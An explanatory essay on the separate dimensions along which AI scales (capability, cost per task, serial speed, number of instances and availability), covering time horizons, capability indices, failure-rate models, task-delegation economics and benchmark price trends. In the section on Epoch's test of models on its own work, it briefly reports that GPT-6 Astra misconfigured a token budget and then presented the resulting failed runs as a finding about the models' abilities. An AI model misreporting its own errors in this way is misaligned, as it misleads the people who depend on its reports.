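# The dimensions along which AI can scale, and what each means for forecasts of its impact

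## The separate ways in which AI can grow

Artificial intelligence (AI) can grow in several ways. A single model can become more capable, its work can become cheaper, it can work faster, more copies of it can run at once, and more people can gain access to it. These changes have different causes and happen at different rates, so a forecast of AI's effect on an economy or a field of research depends on which of them is happening. Even so, writers on the subject often treat them as a single quantity called AI progress.

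According to Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. No model had solved it before, at any price. Meanwhile, tasks that models can already do keep getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, was falling five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a batch of questions that costs $100 to answer one year costs $10 the next, so more people will find it worth asking, even though the answers are no better.

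A single score can mix the two developments, because developers have raised some benchmark results partly by spending more on each question. When *The Price of Progress* held that spending constant, it found slower progress. The slowdown was large on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and much smaller on tests of software repair and competition mathematics.

### Models, tokens and agents

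A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. A training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Inference means running the finished model to get work out of it. Both need computing hardware, or "compute", but more compute for training mainly produces a better model, while more compute for inference gets more work from an existing model.

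Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers charge by the token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes two stages of inference. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel, then generates the output tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. A long answer therefore takes a while even when hardware is plentiful.

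An instance is one running session of a model, and many instances of the same model can run at once. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. One person can direct several agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest one percent of users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day.

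### The five dimensions

Capability per model is the range and difficulty of tasks that one instance can complete at a stated reliability. The definition includes reliability because a model that finishes a job nine times in ten is more useful than one that finishes it one time in ten. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs.

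Cost per unit of work is the money needed to complete a task. It depends on the price of a token, how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model as finishing tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", which would lower the cost even if the token price stayed the same. Cost per successful task is therefore a better measure than token price. It is the total spent on attempts, failures and checking, divided by the number of tasks done acceptably.

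Serial speed is how fast one instance completes steps that must be done one after another. The number of instances is how many can run at the same time. *Counting AGIs* uses the simplest calculation, dividing the available compute by the compute one instance needs. Availability is who is allowed and able to use a capability, from what date, and how much of it they can use.

Current products let buyers adjust some of these separately. Anthropic cut the price of its leading public model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens with *Claude Fable 5.2*, and also offers a fast mode. The fast mode of OpenAI's Astra runs at up to twice the speed for twice the price, according to KNTS in *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT*. Buyers pay more for the speed, while the model's ability stays the same.

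Providers have an engineering reason to charge more for faster output. They can process many customers' requests together on the same chips, which makes each token cheap but slows each session, or give each session more of the hardware at a higher cost. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled this tradeoff and calculated the highest serial speed possible at each cost per token for several popular models.

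A new model often advances along several dimensions at once, which makes them easy to conflate. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer's programs and screens, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score rose by less than seven points, while the time per task fell by nearly half. Users who want tasks done that Sol always failed will care about the score, while those already happy with Sol will mostly notice the speed.

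### Counting successful tasks

Some simple accounting connects most of these quantities. Suppose that an organisation has enough inference capacity to process T tokens a day, that each attempt at a task uses k tokens, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. It can then make T / k attempts a day, of which a fraction p succeed:

successful tasks per day = T × p / k

If the hardware can process 10 million tokens (T), each attempt uses 100,000 (k), and the probability of success is 0.5 (p), the model makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 50. Doubling the hardware raises the number of successes to 100, as does halving the tokens needed per attempt to 50,000. Raising p to 0.75 gives 75 successes. A model that never failed would have 100, so better reliability can at most double the output from this starting point.

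The result is very different for a task that the model almost always fails. With p at 0.01, the same organisation gets one success a day, and a better model that raises p to 0.5 multiplies output fiftyfold. If p is 0, no amount of hardware produces a success. The Navier–Stokes solution differs from a price cut because it raised p from zero, or nearly zero, on a task where cheaper tokens had not helped.

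The inverse of the formula gives the average number of tokens per success, k / p, which is 200,000 in the first example. At $40 per million tokens, each success costs $8 on average, or $400 if p is 0.01. Friar likewise says that better models complete the task in fewer attempts, while better software and hardware make each attempt faster and cheaper.

The arithmetic assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure without effort or expense, and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Both assumptions often fail. An average success rate of p = 0.5 does not show whether a second try will help. If every task is a coin toss, two tries will complete 75% of the tasks, but if the model always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, a second try adds nothing.

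The three terms also affect one another. Inference scaling, which lets a model work longer on each problem, raises k and usually p. If tripling k to 300,000 lifts p from 0.5 to 0.9, daily successes fall from 50 to 30. On the task with p at 0.01, a tenfold rise in k that brings p to 0.5 lifts successes from one to five. So the extra tokens increase successes on hard tasks and can reduce them on easy ones. T also varies with the model and the job. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the world's main AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from one kind of model, depending on how much text each request contained.

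Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and that GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. If OpenAI had used all its capacity on such tasks, it could have made 19 million to 190 million attempts a day. The estimate covers only work that GPT-5 could do, and the tenfold range in tokens per task alone means the result is only approximate.

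Larger jobs have much larger values of k, and the value depends on which tokens are counted. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used teams of agents to re-analyse published finance papers. A typical paper took about 88 agents and 1.29 million output tokens. The total is 126 million tokens, almost a hundred times as many, if we also count everything the agents read, including stored text they read repeatedly. Either number can serve as k if T counts tokens the same way.

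### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all successes equally, so fifty corrected spreadsheets and fifty new theorems give the same total. High scores on general tests also do not show how well a model can do a particular job. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's own scale of model ability.

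Economists' standard model of research runs into the same difficulty, because it treats researchers as interchangeable units of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this model, a large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, as do most people who have managed a research project. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in efficiency act like growth in the number of automated researchers, but they don't help with tasks that AI cannot perform.

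The total also doesn't show who gets the work, since it is the same whether one laboratory uses all the tokens or a million customers share them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general release but kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Forecasters who date a capability's arrival from its first announcement will be too early for most of its possible users.

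Another dimension is how long each task takes. Fifty tasks a day could mean fifty instances that each need 24 hours, or one instance that finishes a task every 29 minutes. The difference matters to a company whose website is down, but may not matter to one with a backlog of invoices. Generating tokens faster does not always shorten the wait much, because agents also wait for programs to run. In the finance study, a typical paper took 22 hours from the first agent to the last, but the agents that carried out the analysis, excluding those that only ran check scripts, worked for about seven hours in total, so most of the wait would have remained even if they had worked instantly.

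### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of this division goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three ways a mind could greatly exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, as Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* defines it following Bostrom, consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

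*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares these kinds of growth to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. The guide also distinguishes speed from numbers. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one person would. More people help when a task can be split into parts, but the parts then have to be coordinated.

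Bostrom held that each form has a different "direct reach", the tasks it is good at straight away, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. The second claim does not include a date, which a forecaster usually needs.

It is less clear whether quality differs in kind from speed. A person with enough paper can follow the steps of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any computation. In principle, then, a person could do by hand whatever a quality superintelligence does, only very slowly, and superior quality would just be speed. Participants in the guide's discussion replied that following a procedure is easier than finding it. A monkey with an unlimited computer, for example, would still have no idea how to use it to get bananas. They also replied that more speed shortens every task in proportion, whereas a better method can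 suddenly make a particular task feasible and leave others unchanged.

The reduction sometimes holds. One participant observed that a faster search through possible designs can look exactly like better judgement, and that repeating an experiment can make up for a cruder method. Where checking takes little effort and p is small but above zero, many quick attempts can substitute for ability. In other cases, the Turing-machine argument is of little use to a forecaster, because doing the calculation by hand could take arbitrarily longer than a person's lifetime.

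Bostrom's three forms correspond to serial speed, number of instances and capability per model. He left out cost and availability because he was classifying minds that might exist, and for that purpose it hardly mattered what one cost to run or who had access to it. For economic effects, these are among the first things to ask about. Chan and colleagues still use the same three dimensions when they describe systems that "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans", but their numerical estimate also depends on cost. They estimate that one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. If those systems cost ten times as much to run, the same hardware would support a tenth of the workforce.

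Researchers have begun to measure the dimensions separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for tasks of different lengths, the amount the company's median researcher spends on inference (more than $600 a day at list prices), the hours that agents work for each hour of human labour (3.1), and the number of researchers who run four or more agents at once. Any of these can rise while another stays the same. The success rates need particular care as a measure of capability, because people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

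| Dimension | Usual measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability per model | Success rate on tasks of known difficulty; time horizon; combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index | What can one instance do, and how reliably? |
| Cost per unit of work | Price per million tokens; cost per successful task | Which tasks are worth paying for? |
| Serial speed | Output tokens per second in one session; minutes per task | How soon does a single task finish? |
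| Number of instances | Sessions running at once; hours of agent work per day | How much work can go on at the same time? |
| Availability | Release dates, access rules and usage limits | Who can use the capability, from when, and how much of it? |

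## What a single model can do

In the formula for successful tasks per day, ability appears as p, the probability that one attempt succeeds, which depends on both the model and the task. The same model may almost always succeed at correcting a spreadsheet formula but almost never at designing a good experiment. Measuring the ability of the model alone therefore requires first ranking tasks by difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ranks tasks by how long people take to complete them. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

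### The time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do tasks that, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), draw on research and software engineering skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that people earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. It then gives models the same tasks with no time limit and plenty of tokens, so a model can fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

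Each model now has a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to that record, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the probability is 80%.

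GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours, a doubling about every seven months. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50%, but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. A user who needs the model to succeed four times in five can therefore give it tasks only about one-fourteenth as long as a user who accepts one success in two. By late May, Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had not expected three to four hours until the end of the year.

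These estimates are imprecise because the latest models fail few of the test's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. An estimate of 14 hours therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR added tasks in January 2026 but said that even the new set had relatively few that the latest models could not do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the second was plainly better. The time horizon is a good guide to change over several years, but it is poor at showing which of several models released around the same time is ahead.

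### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. To address this, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index can compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

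The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best explain all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

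The units of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. Interpreting a difference in scores requires converting it into success rates on particular tests, and the same difference can be a large gain on one test and a modest gain on another.

The record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models that don't was 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a model's score would rise from 20% to 80% within a year on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and in about two and a half years on one with WeirdML's. These times fit the one-to-three-year life of a typical benchmark.

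Epoch AI has placed the break at different dates. An earlier analysis put it in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves by how well each predicted held-out data. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-time jump in ability, followed by growth two to three times as fast.

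Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. A rise of 14 points a year from Epoch AI's score of 137 for o1-mini would have reached about 167 by then. Faster progress might explain the difference, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the result one data point. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, released in June, is 159 to 166, a width equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate.

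A single general score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, so the model with the highest score may not be the best one for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when Astra first took the lead on the general index, it scored a record 170 on the mathematics version but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

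### How success falls as tasks get longer

The 50% horizon is convenient to measure, but few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Working out what a horizon implies at higher reliability requires knowing how success varies with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that fits METR's data well: an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute a human would need for the task. One rationale is that a task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt.

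The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and Ord treats the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), because it must get through two one-hour stretches without failing. It completes four-hour tasks about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). The same agent reaches 80% success on 19-minute tasks, 90% on 9-minute tasks and 99% on 52-second tasks.

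The rule turned out to be too simple. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a Weibull distribution, which adds one number, κ (kappa), for how the risk changes during the task. If h is again the 50% horizon,

probability of success = 0.5^((t / h)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives back Ord's constant rate. Below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax* puts κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models in Hamilton's analysis, and at about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he says that agents probably do not have a constant rate after all. With a 50% horizon of one hour and κ set at 0.7, inside Hamilton's range, the two rules compare like this:

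| Human time for the task | Success, constant risk | Success, falling risk (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, success is more likely on long tasks and less likely on short ones than under a constant risk with the same half-life. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 also suggest a falling risk. A constant risk with a half-life of 14 hours 30 minutes would put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times METR's figure. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off a fitted curve. Hamilton also objects to the curve, which takes its shape from results around the 50% point. He argues that it predicts almost no errors on easy tasks, whereas real systems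 keep making some at random.

The choice of rule greatly affects forecasts. To succeed 99% of the time on one-hour tasks, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours if its risk is constant, and of more than 420 hours if κ is 0.7. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, reaching 69 hours takes about six doublings, or three and a half years, and reaching 420 hours takes nearly nine, or five years. Growth has been faster since late 2024, which shortens both times in proportion. Larger models do not seem to close the gap between the two forecasts, since κ shows no correlation with model size.

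An agent's risk of failure may fall during a task because the opening is the hardest part. It may also fall because tasks of the same length differ, and the agent fails early on those it cannot do, so the attempts still running are mostly on tasks that suit it. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that splitting a long job among several agents makes failure more likely, because each new agent starts again at the high initial risk. That follows from the first explanation, but under the second, an agent that can do the whole job would also do well on its parts, so splitting it would do little harm. Success rates by task length are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

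### When it pays to hand over a task

A model's capability can grow for a long time without changing how people work, and then change it suddenly. Suppose that a person charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $5, and checking the result costs $35. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task, trying the AI first costs on average $40 plus $100 times the chance of failure. This saves money only if the model succeeds more than 40% of the time. A manager who wants to minimize cost would therefore keep giving the task to the person as the model's success rate rises from 20% to 35%, but would try the AI first once it reaches 45%.

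Sometimes checking the model's work takes as long as doing the task, so the model is worth using only if nobody has to check it. If each unnoticed error costs $2,000, the model must succeed more than about 95% of the time for a $5 attempt to be cheaper than paying a person $100. AI can therefore take over two equally difficult tasks years apart because mistakes are easy to spot in one and expensive in the other.

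*Agent Economics* argues that price cuts alone can hardly move the boundary of what agents can profitably do. In the most favourable case, checking is free and an agent can retry until it succeeds. Under Ord's original rule, a task four half-lives long then needs 16 attempts on average, so it breaks even when one attempt costs a sixteenth of the human's fee. Halving the price of an attempt raises the break-even length from four half-lives to five, whereas doubling the half-life raises it to eight of the original half-lives.

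The argument is somewhat weaker if the risk falls during a task. With κ at 0.7, the break-even length starts at about seven times the 50% horizon, and halving the price raises it to ten times, a gain of nearly 40% instead of 25%. Doubling the horizon still doubles the break-even length. Reliability therefore still matters more than price for long tasks, but price matters more than *Agent Economics* suggests.

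### Epoch's test on its own work

Someone has to measure the success rate on a real job, because none of this arithmetic gives it. Epoch AI has done so with its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, its researcher Anson Ho proposes picking tasks that people actually do, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. The agents he tried in February failed every task.

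Epoch then widened the test for the October 2026 round, in which researchers gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

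*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models' work against a checklist, using the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, satisfying 65% of the checklist on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. A manager would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the job is done. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

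In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

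Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models, including these two, also missed the employee standard in the November round. Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on the ECI, more than half a year's progress at the usual rate.

Fable 5.1 did pass the threshold on one task, however. It produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. The sample is small, at one organisation and 11 tasks, and other organisations may have different standards. But the test measures whether the person responsible for the work would accept it, which is what the formula requires.

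### Why benchmarks run ahead of jobs

Leading models also do worse on other tests that resemble paid work than their benchmark scores might suggest. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Part of the increase may come from the later agents' stronger supporting software. The College Fix's *Far from human level* describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which models including GPT-5.5 scored below 25% on professional tasks and averaged 2.6% on the hardest.

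In Epoch's test, models had the context a new employee would have and still fell short. Fable 5.1 had examples of good charts but did not pick up what made them good. This is evidence against the simplest version of a common explanation, that models lack context. On that view, an employee knows the client, the house style and what went wrong last time, while a model starts with a page of instructions. But new employees improve over their first months, and models may not. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported on a benchmark in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. If that holds for office work, the missing context is the kind people acquire on the job, and longer instructions will only partly replace it.

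Unreliability explains why good partial results are worth so little. If a model met each of a task's ten requirements 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. To have a 90% chance of meeting all ten, it would have to meet each one almost 99% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the assignment will miss several at once, so this calculation understates how often a model would meet all ten. But it shows how a model can meet 65% of requirements on average and still produce little or no acceptable work.

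But random slips over a long task cannot be the whole explanation. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the simulated nine-hour workdays in one benchmark, though 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Since Fable 5.2 can complete most of those days, the length of the work alone does not explain its failures at Epoch. The mistakes that Hong and colleagues describe also look like poor judgement, which a second attempt might well repeat.

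The remaining explanation is the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers favour work that they can grade easily, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Epoch's results fit this explanation best. The leading models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and badly where they had to decide what would be informative or what a result meant. METR's tasks need a definite right answer, so its time horizon doesn't measure how well models make those judgements.

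Selection can distort a test in other ways too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their own 206 tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and leave out government and real estate. That is reasonable for comparing frontier models, but a high score on such a test would be weak evidence about the average job. The Remote Labor Index is skewed differently, towards projects in architecture, video and 3D design that require skills most text-based benchmarks don't test. When a forecaster sees a score of 16% on one test and 70% on another, the gap is mostly due to the different work the tests sample.

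### What a capability trend can forecast

A trend in the index can forecast other benchmark scores. If a new test has a difficulty of 188 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, a model with an index score of 174 should score about 5% on it. If the highest index score rises by 14 points a year, the best model should score about 50% on the test a year later and 95% the year after. The forecast has the same shape for any benchmark on the scale, which is why tests that look impossible at launch can be nearly solved two years later.

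Extrapolating the trend assumes that the rate stays the same, and the rate has changed before. Someone who took GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 and added 6 points a year would have forecast about 148 for November 2026. GPT-5 had passed that level by August 2025. The superforecasters who expected a three-hour horizon at the end of 2026 were about seven months too late, even though they had much more recent data.

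Forecasting when models will take over a job requires more than the trend. We also need to know how difficult the job is on the same scale, which nobody knows until models have tried it. The required reliability and the cost of checking matter too, and both depend on the employer and on what happens after a mistake. Epoch knows that Fable 5.1 was good enough for its basic charts because it tested the model on them. It still has no date for its graphic design, and it would need a new test to set one even if the index rose another 14 points.

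## What a unit of AI work costs

Even if a model can do a job, an employer still has to decide whether the model is worth paying for. People quote four different prices for AI work, and some can rise while others fall.

The price per token is what a provider charges for text, usually quoted per million tokens. The price of a benchmark score is the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a given test with any model on sale. The price per attempt is the cost of having one model try one task once, whether or not it succeeds. Employers need to know the cost per successful task, which also includes the cost of failures, checking and repairs, but price lists show only the price per token.

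The price per token can rise while the cost of getting the same result falls, so token prices alone can be misleading. This happened on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the total cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

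Token prices also differ widely between models sold at the same time. *Commodifying thinking* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, ten times the price of Haiku 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. Providers can change these prices overnight. In July 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price by 80% and the more capable Terra's by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency gains for the cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the models had been out for only three weeks and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure on American developers.

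Prices per attempt also vary widely. Shortly before those cuts, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices, ran the GPT-5.6 family on its index of coding tasks. Sol, the most capable model, scored 80 and Luna scored 75, but Luna cost about 80% less per task. If Luna's token use and Sol's price stayed the same, the July cut would have lowered the cost of an attempt with Luna to about 4% of the cost with Sol. Whether Luna is then the better buy depends on what happens to the tasks that Luna fails and Sol would have completed.

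### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026) tracked this for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye report that the price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics scores and 7- to 10-fold a year for scores on game puzzles.

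In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. This drop was unusually steep, since a rate of 13-fold a year would have cut the cost less than 50-fold over the same period.

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the price falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the slowdown between those two points is steady, a newly reached score gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year and nine times cheaper in its second. A forecaster who assumed a 13-fold drop in each year would underestimate the first drop and overestimate the second.

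Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a slower average fall, the five- to tenfold a year already mentioned from *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running each benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted an equation:

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here t is the date in years, and the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a model must improve more to gain a point. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a competition mathematics test. The estimate for software repair was 4.7-fold, but it came from 13 data points and its margin of error is so wide that the cost may not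 have fallen at all.

The MIT team also tried to separate the causes of the decline. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold of that, which leaves a little over threefold a year for better algorithms, which here include better training data and more efficient model designs. Dividing the overall rate by the open-weight rate leaves a further 1.2-fold on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME, which the team attributes to shrinking profit margins. Margins therefore explain most of the difference between the overall rates on the two tests, and companies cannot keep cutting margins for long.

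The gap between the MIT and Epoch estimates is less serious than it looks. MIT's 90% range for AIME runs from about 5-fold to 26-fold, which includes Roodman's rates for mathematics. The MIT prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, while Roodman's run into 2026. He also searched across reasoning settings and token budgets, whereas the MIT data include different settings for only some models, so he could find cheaper ways to reach the same score. The average also depends on how many recently reached scores it includes. In the MIT data, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

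An earlier study by Epoch AI tracked the token price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a test, and found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The study did not account for how many tokens the models used. Reasoning models write far more tokens than their predecessors, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI now says that the study is not ideal evidence.

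In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found much slower falls using a price index of the kind statistical agencies use for computers. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated the models' capabilities from public benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the token price of an unchanged model fell about 7% a year. At constant capability, token prices fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, and his other methods gave falls of between 29% and 59%. All of the 40% fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

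| What the price measures | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| A token from one unchanged model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| A token at constant capability, averaged over the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| A fixed benchmark score, from the most cost-effective models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| A fixed benchmark score, by the cheapest route across models and settings | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

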